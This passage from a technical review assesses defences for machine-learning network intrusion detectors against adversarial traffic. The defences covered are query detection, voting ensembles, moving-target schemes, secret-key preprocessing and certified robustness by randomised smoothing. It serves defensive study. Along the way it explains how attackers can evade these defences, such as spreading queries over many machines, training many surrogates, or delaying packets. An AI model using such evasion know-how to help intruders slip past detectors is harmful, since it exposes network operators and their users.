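Query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of the same flow, and Zhang and colleagues look for this repetition.

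Their system keeps a buffer of the last 500 flows from each IP address. It doesn't compare the flows column by column. A convolutional network, the similarity encoder, first turns each flow into three numbers, so that similar flows end up close together. To train it, the researchers took each flow and a copy with random noise added, along with two unrelated flows, and minimised

$$\|e-\tilde e\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\;0.5^2-\|e_m-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

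Here $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the encodings of the flow and its noisy copy, and $e_m$ and $e_n$ are those of the unrelated flows. Minimising the first term pulls the similar pair together, while minimising the second separates the unrelated pair until they are 0.5 apart.

When a new flow arrives, the system calculates its average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours in the buffer. If that average is below a threshold, the system treats the address as an attacker's and can block it. About 86% of similar pairs and 10% of unrelated pairs were closer than the threshold, so in a full buffer of unrelated flows, around 50 would be that close by chance, well short of the 200 neighbours used in the average. Zhang and colleagues found no false alarms when they simulated traffic from their training set.

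That simulation may overstate how well the method works, because real senders repeat themselves. A monitoring program that contacts a server every minute, or a cheap sensor that reports the same reading all day, could easily fill a buffer with 200 near-identical flows. A defender would need to list such senders as exceptions or test the threshold on the network's own traffic.

The defence works very well against query-based attacks. Four of the five attacks set off the alarm at their 201st query, as soon as the buffer held enough neighbours, and the fifth did so within 208. One attack, which estimates gradients from queries, never succeeded again. Adding the defence to the retrained detectors reduced attack success by an average of 8.56 percentage points in attack-type detection and 12.38 points in benign-or-malicious detection. Most of the remaining successes involved traffic that the detectors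 missed even when it was unaltered.

Each address has its own buffer, so an attacker who controls many machines can make far more than 200 queries in total. A shared buffer would catch more of these queries, but it would also collect similar benign flows from unrelated users.

A more basic limitation of query detection is that a transferred attack needs no queries to the target, because the attacker searches on a surrogate model instead. Ennaji and colleagues list this among the main attractions of transfer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could prepare white-box attacks on their own models and try to transfer them, but tested query detection only against attacks that query the target.

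A transferred attack may take several attempts, but seldom enough to set off the alarm. If 7% of altered flows get through independently of one another, as in the earlier example, the chance that the first 200 all fail is less than one in a million, so the attacker would almost certainly succeed before the alarm could sound. If the attempts aren't independent and the target catches this kind of flow every time, the alarm may eventually sound, but the intrusion detector will already have caught the flows that triggered it.

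Query detection may still catch some transferred attacks, because it measures repetition whatever the reason for it. Password guessing sends thousands of nearly identical flows from one address, so the system might detect it even if the attacker had prepared the disguise elsewhere. It would not help with an intrusion that needs only a few flows, such as a single SQL injection. Query detection is therefore worth having, but a defender can't rely on it to stop transferred attacks. The signals available in a single flow matter more for that, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

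### What should happen to rejected traffic?

An image classification system can request another picture when it rejects one, but a network has to either block a rejected flow or let it through. Blocking is the strictest choice, but if the check wrongly rejects 1% of benign traffic, a network with a million benign flows a day would break 10,000 legitimate connections daily. Raising an alarm instead keeps the connections working but leaves staff to review the alarms.

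Sending rejected flows to a slower automatic check that uses different information would take less staff time. Flow records contain no payload, so a program that inspects the packets might find a known signature. If the traffic is encrypted, the server's logs may still contain repeated failed logins. Even a 10% rejection rate would send only about 1.2 flows a second to this stage, which a machine can handle. If the second check raised false alarms on 0.1% of them, staff would get about 100 extra alerts a day instead of 100,000. This would work only if the two checks made different mistakes, and an attack that neither check flags would still get through.

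Blocking an address, as Zhang and colleagues propose, can also cut off many other users who share it, for example in an office or on a mobile network. An attacker who is blocked immediately can work out which query was detected, so Zhang and colleagues suggest waiting for a few more queries before blocking, although this allows more attempts.

Rejected flows could also be useful as training data, since they may contain new kinds of attack, but an attacker can send flows specifically so that the defender will train on them. Olukola and Rahimi note that if their own system adjusted its weights while in use, it would have to distinguish real changes in attacks from attempts to mislead it. Someone should therefore confirm what a rejected flow was before it goes into the next training set, which again limits how many flows the system can reject.

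## Does using several models, or keeping the model secret, stop transferred attacks?

A defender can try to stop transferred attacks by running several models, so that an altered flow has to mislead more than one of them, or by hiding enough about the target that an attacker can't build a good surrogate. Both defences depend on models failing on different flows, but the transfer results suggest that models often fail on the same ones.

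### How votes combine

In a majority vote, a flow gets the label that most of the models assign. Under a stricter rule, which malware researchers call veto voting, the system labels a flow benign only if every model does, so a single malicious label raises an alarm.

Suppose 30% of altered flows get past each of three models. If the models fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the flows get past all three. But if 90% of the flows that mislead one model also mislead a second, and 90% of those also mislead the third, then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3% get past all three, which is little better than the 30% that get past a single model.

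The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The table shows the results if each model wrongly flags 1% of benign flows and these errors overlap in the same two patterns.

| | Independent errors | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Altered flows that pass the strict rule | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| Altered flows that pass a majority vote | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| False alarms under the strict rule | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| False alarms under a majority vote | 0.03% | 1.1% |

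If the models' errors are independent, the strict rule blocks most altered flows but nearly triples false alarms, from 10,000 to almost 30,000 a day on the million-flow network. If their errors overlap, the rule adds few false alarms but gives little protection. The majority vote is then slightly worse than one model, because two models are enough to let a flow through and the models usually miss the same altered flows.

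Adding more models of the same kind helps slowly. If each model alone fails with probability $p$, and each further model fails in a share $r$ of the cases where all the earlier ones did, $n$ models under the strict rule let through

$$p\,r^{\,n-1}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, the defender would need 24 models to match three independent ones, so lowering $r$ helps far more than adding models.

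### The strict rule on three detectors

Zhang and colleagues applied the strict rule to their perceptron, convolutional network and LSTM hybrid, then reran their five query-based attacks against the combined detector. The average attack success rate fell from 27% to about 10% for benign-or-malicious detection, and from 22% to about 13% for attack-type detection.

The improvement came almost entirely from certain kinds of traffic. These are the success rates of the attack that needed the fewest queries, in benign-or-malicious detection:

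| Traffic | Perceptron | Convolutional network | LSTM hybrid | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 40% | 1% | 41% | 1% |
| Slow denial of service | 99% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| FTP password guessing | 68% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| SSH password guessing | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| HOIC flood | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |

On each kind of traffic, the combined detector did about as well as its best member. The perceptron protected it against disguised SSH password guessing, and the convolutional network did the same against botnet traffic. On traffic where all three models were equally weak, voting made no difference. Infiltration and HOIC traffic made up more than nine tenths of the flows that still got through.

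A defender could use a table like this to choose which models vote. Overall accuracy would not help, because the three detectors were almost equally accurate on ordinary traffic. A fourth model would be worth adding only if it recognised disguised infiltration or HOIC traffic.

The strict rule added few false alarms. The published precision and detection rate imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.6% for the perceptron alone to 0.7% for the combined detector, or roughly 800 more false alarms a day on the million-flow network. The three models evidently flag many of the same benign flows. The combined detector also found 95.4% of unaltered attacks, the same as the perceptron alone, so the models must miss many of the same malicious flows too.

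These attacks targeted the whole vote directly, which is a harder test of the defence than transfer from one surrogate. Only about 7% of an attacker's flows transferred from the perceptron to the convolutional network, so at most about 7% could have got past all three models. An attacker who trained surrogates of all three kinds might do better by looking for flows that mislead all of them.

Combining adversarial training with voting gave mixed results. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the three models, the vote's average attack success rate fell to about 11% for attack-type detection but rose to about 12% for benign-or-malicious detection. In the second task, 82% of the adversarial examples made against the vote before retraining still got past it, compared with 40% to 53% for the single models. Examples that had misled all three models probably involved traffic that none of them could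 recognise well, and retraining did little to change that. The combined detector's false-alarm rate also rose to about 1.1%, because it combined three retrained models that were each more likely to flag traffic as malicious.

### Majority votes against transferred examples

Alatawi tested voting directly against transferred attacks, with less success. The vote combined the nine detectors that did best on unaltered traffic: seven tree models, the small perceptron and the surrogate network. A plain majority vote missed 60% of the adversarial examples. Averaging the models' probabilities missed 55%, and a model trained to combine their outputs missed 52%. By the calculation used earlier for this study, the nine detectors on their own missed an average of about 55% of the adversarial examples, so the majority vote did slightly worse than its average member.

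The surrogate was a poor choice of ensemble member because the attacks were designed to mislead it, so its vote was almost no use against them. The seven tree models also learn in similar ways from the same columns. Choosing members by their accuracy on ordinary traffic does not make them fail in different ways.

The results also varied widely by attack. PGD got past the combined detectors 98% of the time and FGSM 95%, both higher than either attack's median against the separate models. But JSMA succeeded only 13% of the time, and the Carlini-Wagner version that limits the largest change only 9%.

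A majority vote tends to exaggerate whatever most of its members do. If nine independent models each miss a certain kind of altered flow 85% of the time, a majority of them miss it more than 99% of the time. If each misses it 20% of the time, the majority misses it only 2% of the time. Real models are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but it does not reverse. Majority voting therefore helps most against attacks that already transfer poorly, and can make those that transfer best more successful.

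The strict rule would have done better with the same nine models. LightGBM alone caught about 75% of the altered flows, so at most about 25% could have got past all nine. But the rule would also have raised a false alarm whenever any of the nine models did, and LightGBM alone did so on about 6% of benign flows.

### An adversarially trained ensemble

Alatawi also built an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models. Some of the models learned from different samples of the training data, and others concentrated on flows that earlier models had got wrong. Adversarial training alone had cut PGD's success rate to 5% but left ZOO's at 44%. Against the ensemble, ZOO succeeded 27% of the time and the other seven attacks never succeeded, for an average success rate of 3%.

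That looks like a decisive win for combining the defences, but the comparison favours the ensemble. Its average of 3% stands against 25% for adversarial training alone, and the 25% is an average over all the retrained models, including weak linear ones. Alatawi built the ensemble from the best of them. The paper scores each detector with an index,

$$\text{RI} = \frac{BA + F_1 - ASR + 1}{3},$$

where $BA$ is balanced accuracy, $F_1$ combines precision and detection rate, and $ASR$ is the attack success rate. A single adversarially trained LightGBM scored 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the ensemble. Since $BA$ and $F_1$ can't exceed 1, a score of 0.95 means that at most about 16% of adversarial examples got past the single model, and probably fewer. Much of the drop from 25% to 3% therefore came from choosing LightGBM, before any models were combined.

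The training and test examples (about 821,000 and 205,000) also came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate. Each attack leaves a pattern that a model can learn, as Alatawi's own classifier of attack types showed. An ensemble that recognises those patterns may do much worse on examples from a different surrogate or a new attack. The paper's abstract also measures the improvement from an undefended average of 41%, but the paper's other results fit an average of 56%.

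Other recent ensembles provide weaker evidence. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an adversarially trained ensemble that detected 88% to 91% of attacks disguised by a generative network, depending on the dataset. The conventional classifiers in its comparison had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how much combining models helped beyond the adversarial training.

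*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) puts a six-model majority vote after an anomaly check and a smoothing step. On adversarial flows from CIC-IDS2017, the vote alone was 83.0% accurate and the full system 84.5%, while an undefended support vector machine scored 86.5%. The support vector machine was probably giving every flow the same label. If 86.5% of the test flows belong to one class, a model that always chooses that class has an accuracy of 0.865, a weighted precision of 0.865² = 0.748 and a weighted F1 of 0.802, which are exactly the support vector machine's published scores. A detector that ignored its input would then have beaten the full system on accuracy, so it is hard to conclude anything about the vote from these results.

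### Vetoes in malware detection

The strict rule, a veto, has a longer record in malware detection. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared it with majority voting and other defences on two Android datasets and one Windows dataset. No transferred example got past the veto on the Windows data, where the attacker could add features to a program but not remove them. Against a query attack on one of the Android datasets, the veto held the evasion rate to about 20%, while majority voting gave minimal protection.

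However, the veto had a much higher false-alarm rate than most of the other defences. *NatGVD* (2025) describes the same trade-off for models that look for vulnerabilities in source code, and warns that the extra false alerts could be unacceptable in practice. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because their three detectors raised similar false alarms. A defender who chose more varied models would get more protection from the veto, but should also expect more false alarms.

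### Changing the model over time

A moving-target defence changes which model responds to queries. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) gives the usual reason for this, which is that attackers can repeatedly attack a fixed model that keeps answering queries, even if it has been adversarially trained.

The simplest way to use several models is to pick one at random for each flow. This makes the detector harder to study, but it doesn't lower the average success rate of transferred examples. If each of three models misses 30% of altered flows, a random choice among them also misses 30%. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this scheme weak when the attacker knows the candidate models, since one example may mislead all of them.

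Random choice can even help an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose a flow misleads one of three models. A fixed detector that happens to use one of the other two will catch it every time. If the system picks a model at random each time, the attacker can send the flow again, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%.$$

Four of those attempts may well raise alarms, which still helps the defender if staff act on them quickly. The defence makes more sense against a flood or a long-running botnet, because the attacker can't rely on one disguise working every time.

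Rashid and Such tested four moving-target defences. DeepMTD and Morphence replace their models from time to time, while MTDeep and StratDef choose among models when a query arrives. The attacker could query the defence about 1,400 to 1,500 times, train four kinds of surrogate on the answers, and keep only examples that misled most of the surrogates. Up to 96% of those examples then got past the defences on the two Android datasets, and up to 42% on the Windows one. Most of the defences did no better than a single adversarially trained network.

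Several of these moving-target defences hardly changed in practice. DeepMTD replaces its models only when the system is idle, and its answers barely varied. MTDeep calculates how often to use each model, and in these tests it settled on a single one. Against both, an adversarial example that worked once worked in all 100 repeated attempts. Morphence changed its models after a fixed number of queries, about 1,000 in the test setup, and an outsider could estimate that number by watching when the answers changed.

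StratDef chose among different model families and did best against transferred attacks. On one of the Android datasets, fewer than 1% of the transferred examples got past it, but query attacks were still effective there.

Rashid and Such recommend using different families of model and rotating them on a schedule that users can't influence. They also advise designers to assume that attackers will learn the settings, and to combine rotation with query detection. These recommendations come from experiments that edited lists of program features, so the percentages are weak evidence about network flows. But DeepMTD and MTDeep failed because of how they chose their models, and designers of intrusion detectors could easily make the same mistakes.

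*Apollon* (Paya, Arroni and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrusion detector that switches between classifiers. The detector estimates how well each classifier performs and how uncertain that estimate is. For each flow, it draws a random value from each classifier's range of plausible performance, uses the classifier with the highest value, and updates the estimate based on the result. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain options at first and increasingly favours whichever seems best. Paya and colleagues report that the detector catches attacks without losing performance on ordinary traffic. They argue that the added unpredictability stops attackers from learning, in a realistic amount of time, how the detector behaves.

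Thompson sampling may not provide that uncertainty for long. It is meant to find the best option, so if one classifier is clearly better than the rest, the system will end up using it for nearly every flow, much as MTDeep did. Updating the estimates also requires knowing whether each label was correct, which is seldom known on a live network. A successful evasion looks like correctly labelled benign traffic, so without later investigation the system might reward the classifier that missed it.

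Some newer systems, including *DYNAMITE* (2025) and *SAGE* (2025), choose a defence for each flow without randomness. *DYNAMITE* trains a boosted-tree model to make this choice, using adversarial examples that are each marked with the defence that handled them best. This approach can use each model's strengths, but an attacker can imitate the resulting fixed system, because the chooser and its defences together form one larger model that will make consistent mistakes.

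### Retraining a public model in secret

Hiding how a model works may prevent an attacker from building good surrogates, whether the defender uses one model or several. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea more thoroughly than any other study of a security classifier in use. It examines Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail uses Magika, along with other checks, to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistakes the type, a malicious file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise it.

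Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could attack an exact copy. By changing 13 bytes while keeping the files valid, the researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of the files they tested. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious test file through Gmail's whole scanning system to their own account.

They then looked for ways to make attacks on public copies transfer less well to the version in Gmail. They measured success on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognises, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the defence except its random choices and secrets. This is strict but sensible, because a defence that fails once someone describes it is hard to rely on for years.

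The simplest defence was to train the same network again from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private. For attacks that changed ten bytes, this cut the success rate from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker can retrain in the same way. When the researchers trained more surrogates and looked for changes that misled all of them, the success rate rose back towards that of a direct attack, and even one extra surrogate made a considerable difference.

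Changing the architecture produced the same pattern. An attack built on one public model transferred less well to a private model with a different design. The researchers then gave the attacker several surrogate models with one to four convolutional layers and various filter sizes. Attacks built on all of them together transferred better, though the researchers note that this could not guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

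### Hiding the preprocessing

A defender can also keep secret which parts of the input the model receives. Magika reads bytes from the start, middle and end of a file, so Nasr and colleagues shifted the three segments by secret amounts and varied their lengths. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate. However, training up to 4,096 surrogates, each with its own guess at the segments, again raised the attack's success rate, this time above 90%. An attacker who could also query the private model could narrow down the secret and needed fewer surrogates.

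This result is relevant to whether keeping features private will protect an intrusion detector. A company might secretly compute flow statistics over unusual time windows or leave out certain columns. That would make the attacker's work harder, but the number of sensible choices is limited, and intrusion detectors are quick to train. At the speed of Nasir and colleagues' small undefended network, training 4,096 surrogates for 20 passes each would take about 68 days on one machine like theirs, but less than a day on 100 of them. Secret preprocessing is therefore probably enough to discourage a casual attacker, but not one with a moderate budget.

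### Making the private model harder to imitate

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they trained a private model on examples made against the public one, with 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. The model resisted attacks that changed no more bytes than its training examples did, but the success rate of attacks that changed more approached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training examples had 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15. At Gmail's scale even a drop of two percentage points would affect many files, so they didn't pursue this defence further.

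Another method, which they took from earlier work by Hong and colleagues, aims directly at the alignment of gradients that lets attacks transfer. If the defender publishes one model and keeps another private, training can push the two models' gradients apart. The public model minimises

$$L(\theta', x, y) + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta', x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta'$ are the public parameters, $\theta$ the private ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term keeps the public model accurate, and the second penalises gradients that point the same way.

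This "unpairing" barely affected accuracy and reduced transfer from the published model. But it separates the private model from only one public model. An attacker can start from the public model, apply the same training method, and produce more models whose gradients point in other directions. The attacks became more effective again as the number of these surrogates grew. Unpairing also does little for a company that publishes no model, because it has no control over the surrogates that outsiders train.

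### A secret key

All of these defences except adversarial training relied on a secret that an attacker could approximate by training enough surrogates. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a secret with too many possible values for an attacker to cover. They used the first step of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the file's bytes under a secret key before classification. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An AES key has at least 128 bits, so there are more than $10^{38}$ possible keys, compared with perhaps thousands of plausible ways to choose the segments.

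Full AES would make the model useless because it repeats its mixing step ten or more times, so changing any bit of a 16-byte block changes the whole block unpredictably. Two files with slightly different headers would seem unrelated. A single standard round spreads a change in one byte to at most four bytes, which leaves some of the original pattern for a neural network to learn. Accuracy stayed close to its previous level with one round but fell significantly with more. The researchers also scrambled each block separately, because a mode that links each block to the previous one reduced accuracy too much.

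In a test of the scrambling defence, the attacker had 512 surrogate models with different keys and starting points, all trained on similar data. Even so, changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, whereas changing 13 bytes had succeeded 90% of the time before the defence. Scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

Some of the remaining 20% may not be due to transfer. The defended model also made mistakes when the researchers changed many bytes at random. Any large enough change can make a file unfamiliar to the model, and with 113 possible file types, many wrong answers are possible. A detector with only two labels would not necessarily label a heavily altered attack as harmless.

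An attacker who obtained the key and the parameters could still attack the defended model directly, and the researchers found that attacks using queries to that model succeeded more often than transferred ones. They claim only that having the public version no longer gives an attacker an advantage, and examples made on entirely unrelated models might still work. The number of changed bytes is also only a rough measure of effort, because a malicious file can contain thousands of bytes that an attacker is free to change.

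### Would a key work for network traffic?

Nasr and colleagues think their defence worked because file types differ so much, and they leave open whether it would work on subtler tasks. Flow records look like a difficult case. Files of the same type often share a fixed sequence of bytes, which remains recognisable after scrambling because the same key always turns it into the same result. In a flow record, the useful information is mostly in the size of the numbers. Durations of 0.50 and 0.51 seconds mean nearly the same thing, but scrambling their bytes could make them look unrelated, so a detector would need far more examples to learn from them.

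Milder secrets, such as putting the columns in a secret order or multiplying each by a secret factor, would preserve the numerical information but protect less, because slowing the traffic would still have much the same effect on the retrained detector. A detector that reads packet bytes is more like Magika and might be a better candidate for scrambling, at least where the payload isn't already encrypted.

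A key also works best when the model stays on the defender's machines. Gmail can keep its key on Google's servers, where attackers see at most whether a message arrives. A vendor that sells intrusion detectors has to ship the key inside the product, and an attacker who buys one may be able to extract it. The vendor could give each customer a different key so that extracting one wouldn't expose the others, but it would have to train and test a separate model for each customer.

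## Can robustness be proved?

The evidence for the defences so far comes from experiments in which researchers ran some attacks and counted how many got through. A detector that withstands all of these attacks may still fail against one nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated size can change a model's decision on a particular input. It covers every alteration in the allowed set $S$, whichever model the attacker used to find it.

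For a linear detector, we can prove robustness by calculating the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The surrogate in the earlier examples had weights (2, 1, 0) and gave a malicious flow a score of 0.9. That flow is $0.9/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.40$ from the boundary, so no alteration with a smaller Euclidean length can change its label. A neural network's boundary is curved, and finding the exact distance to it can take too much computation.

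A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. A detector that labelled every flow benign would never change its output and would miss every attack. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

### Voting over noisy copies

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that later work on traffic builds on. The method has four steps:

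1. Make many copies of the flow and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every feature of each copy.
2. Classify each copy with the ordinary detector.
3. Give the flow the label that most copies received.
4. Use the size of the majority to compute how far the flow could move without changing that label.

With two labels, if the majority label has probability $p$, the safe radius is

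$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.25, a probability of 0.90 gives 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The radius limits the overall length of the alteration.

The formula works because altering a flow by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the detector's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the majority's probability falls to

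$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

With noise of 0.25 and a starting probability of 0.90, the probability is still at least 0.81 after a shift of 0.1, 0.68 after 0.2, and 0.50 after 0.32, where a majority is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p$ alone.

This argument does not depend on the detector's design, so smoothing can be applied to a perceptron, an LSTM or a random forest. That makes it a cross-model defence in both senses discussed earlier. But the radius will be small or zero unless the detector gives most noisy copies the same label, which usually requires training it on noisy flows.

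Measuring $p$ exactly would take infinitely many copies, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use a small batch of copies to pick the likely majority label and a larger, separate batch to count how often it appears. They then replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 190 of 200 copies agree, the observed share is 95%, but the bound is only about 88%, which cuts the radius from 0.41 to 0.30. If the bound is 50% or lower, the system abstains.

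The number of copies therefore limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label:

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest radius with noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the input. On a large image dataset in 2019, raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Labelling an image with 100 copies, without computing its radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An intrusion detector that abstained this often would have the same problem as one that rejects too many flows.

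### Fitting the noise to traffic

Adding equal noise to every feature suits images better than network flows. A shift of 0.1 in a flow's scaled duration may leave it looking ordinary, while the same shift in another feature may move it across the detector's decision boundary. Because the noise is equal, the most sensitive feature limits how much the detector can tolerate on all of them.

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits the noise to each feature instead. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked image purifiers.) *BARS* first adjusts the relative noise in each feature so that noisy copies land near the detector's decision boundary, then scales all the noise together until the average radius stops growing. If feature $i$ has noise $w_i$, its safe radius is $w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so less sensitive features get larger radii.

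The researchers tested BARS on three existing neural detectors. Kitsune, which learns normal traffic, processed packets from a network of internet-connected devices. CADE, which detects unfamiliar kinds of traffic, and ACID, which classifies traffic by type, used flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The researchers made 10,000 noisy copies of each input. The table shows mean radii, with wrong predictions counted as zero.

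| Detector and traffic | Equal noise | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign | 0.195 | 0.341 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.094 | 0.175 |
| ACID, HOIC flood | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 |

Fitting the noise helped in every case, but the improvement is hard to interpret because each radius is an average over features. Suppose a detector has two features and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2. Noise of 0.1 on both gives each a radius of 0.2. Noise of 0.05 on one and 0.55 on the other gives radii of 0.1 and 1.1, so the average triples to 0.6, even though an attacker now needs to change the first feature only half as much. Each feature's radius also assumes that no other feature changes. An attacker who alters several features together can leave the certified region with a smaller change to each.

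The table uses the simpler version of BARS, which changes only the size of the noise. A more general version also changes its shape and gives larger radii, such as 0.421 for Kitsune. However, its theorem assumes that the altered flow is smoothed with noise that depends on the alteration, and a defender who sees only the altered flow can't know what that noise should be. For CADE and ACID, both versions also fit separate noise to each class of traffic. The proof holds only if the noise is the same before and after the alteration, so a deployed system can't safely choose the noise from the label it first gives a flow, because the alteration may change that label.

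Computation is less of an obstacle here than with images. The simpler version certified 10,000 benign flows for ACID in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, certifying a day's traffic on the million-flow network would take about 50 minutes.

Protection is partial outside the certified region. Wang and colleagues retrained ACID with the fitted noise, then attacked its ability to recognise FTP password guessing, changing each feature by up to 0.2. PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 45%, but an attack that uses a trained generator still succeeded 85% of the time.

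Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *MARS*. They used the gradient of the smoothed detector as well as the majority's probability, which can prove a larger region safe, and tried three kinds of noise suited to different measures of perturbation size. On data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, certified accuracy for CADE stayed at 100% up to a radius of 0.4, while the earlier methods dropped sharply just above 0.15. The mean certified radius improved much less consistently, by under 1% in five of nine comparisons with BARS but by 94% for SSH password guessing.

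Huang and colleagues also found that ACID was most sensitive to the gaps between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of forward packets. The changes it is certified to withstand are therefore smallest for timing, which an attacker can alter simply by delaying packets.

### Calculating bounds layer by layer

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each feature could take after an allowed alteration. It then works out the range each unit in the first layer could produce, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the malicious score stays above the benign score over the whole range, no allowed alteration can evade the detector. Unlike smoothing, this method doesn't use random copies, so the proof applies to the original network and has no chance of sampling error.

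The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output the same feature, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The CROWN family of methods reduces this error by tracking linear relationships between units. Its more exact methods also split the problem into smaller cases, which takes longer.

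Wang and colleagues compared BARS with three bound-propagation methods. On Kitsune, the fastest gave a mean radius of 0.281 and the best 0.300, both below BARS's 0.341. None of the three could certify ACID, because they had no suitable bounds for its sine-based units. Such methods need separate rules for each kind of unit, so they are less portable than smoothing.

The published running times overstate BARS's speed advantage over the CROWN methods. For 1,000 Kitsune packets, BARS took about 14 seconds, the fastest CROWN method 194 seconds and the slowest nearly four hours. But the CROWN methods ran 100 times with different budgets to trace a full curve. Checking one budget would take the fastest of them about 2 seconds, less than BARS needs. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, but many flow-based detectors are much smaller,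 and Alatawi's surrogate had only 192 hidden units.

Some robustness scores described as certified are only estimates. CLEVER, which Raj and colleagues list among their "certified robustness metrics", uses samples to estimate the smallest alteration that would succeed as an attack. Their scores were below 1.5 for reconnaissance traffic and above 8.0 for password guessing. These scores may help a defender find weak spots, but an alteration smaller than the estimate could still succeed.

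### Adding noise only to features an attacker can set

Smoothing every feature also protects against changes that no outsider could make, such as changing how many bytes the victim's server sends. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that the attacker sets directly. Its detectors are two eight-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which read the flow record as text and return a label. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, the noise covers 14 of 25 features, including the destination port, flags and forward packet counts.

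Li converts a limit on the change to each feature into a radius so that the two measures can be compared. Changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives a total change of length $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.19$. At that radius, certified accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 69% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, it was 65% and 100%. These figures come from only 160 and 120 test flows. With noise of 0.25 and 200 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.46. A limit of 0.15 per feature requires a radius of 0.56, so no flow on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 could be certified for that limit.

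Adding noise only to the attacker's features makes the certificate more relevant, but it is less clear that it makes certification easier. Llama 3 reached 76% certified accuracy this way at a small radius of 0.05, compared with 4% when the noise covered every feature. Most of that gap came from training, since the model had seen noise only in the attacker's features. When Li trained another model with noise in every feature, it reached 57%, and on HIKARI-2021 it did better than the selective method (99% against 82%). In a further test with models trained that way, noise on randomly chosen features gave an average of 72%, compared with 70% for the attacker's features.

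The proof also assumes that the other features stay fixed, but real changes to traffic may alter them. Li excludes the average gap between packets in a flow because it depends on both machines. An attacker who adds or delays packets still changes that average, even without controlling it precisely, and the certificate then no longer applies.

Judging from the published averages, Llama 3 correctly classified and certified only about 59% of benign flows on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at a radius of 0.05. A defender who treated every uncertified flow as suspicious would therefore raise false alarms on around 40% of benign traffic. Each flow also needs more than 200 runs of a large language model, which Li says rules out real-time use.

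Li also tested whether attacks transfer to the smoothed detector. PGD examples made with boosted trees as the surrogate misled it 8.6% of the time on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and at most 1.6% of the time on HIKARI-2021. They misled the same detector more often without smoothing. These results are consistent with the theory, but a few transferred attacks aren't enough to test a guarantee about every alteration.

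### How much real change fits inside a radius?

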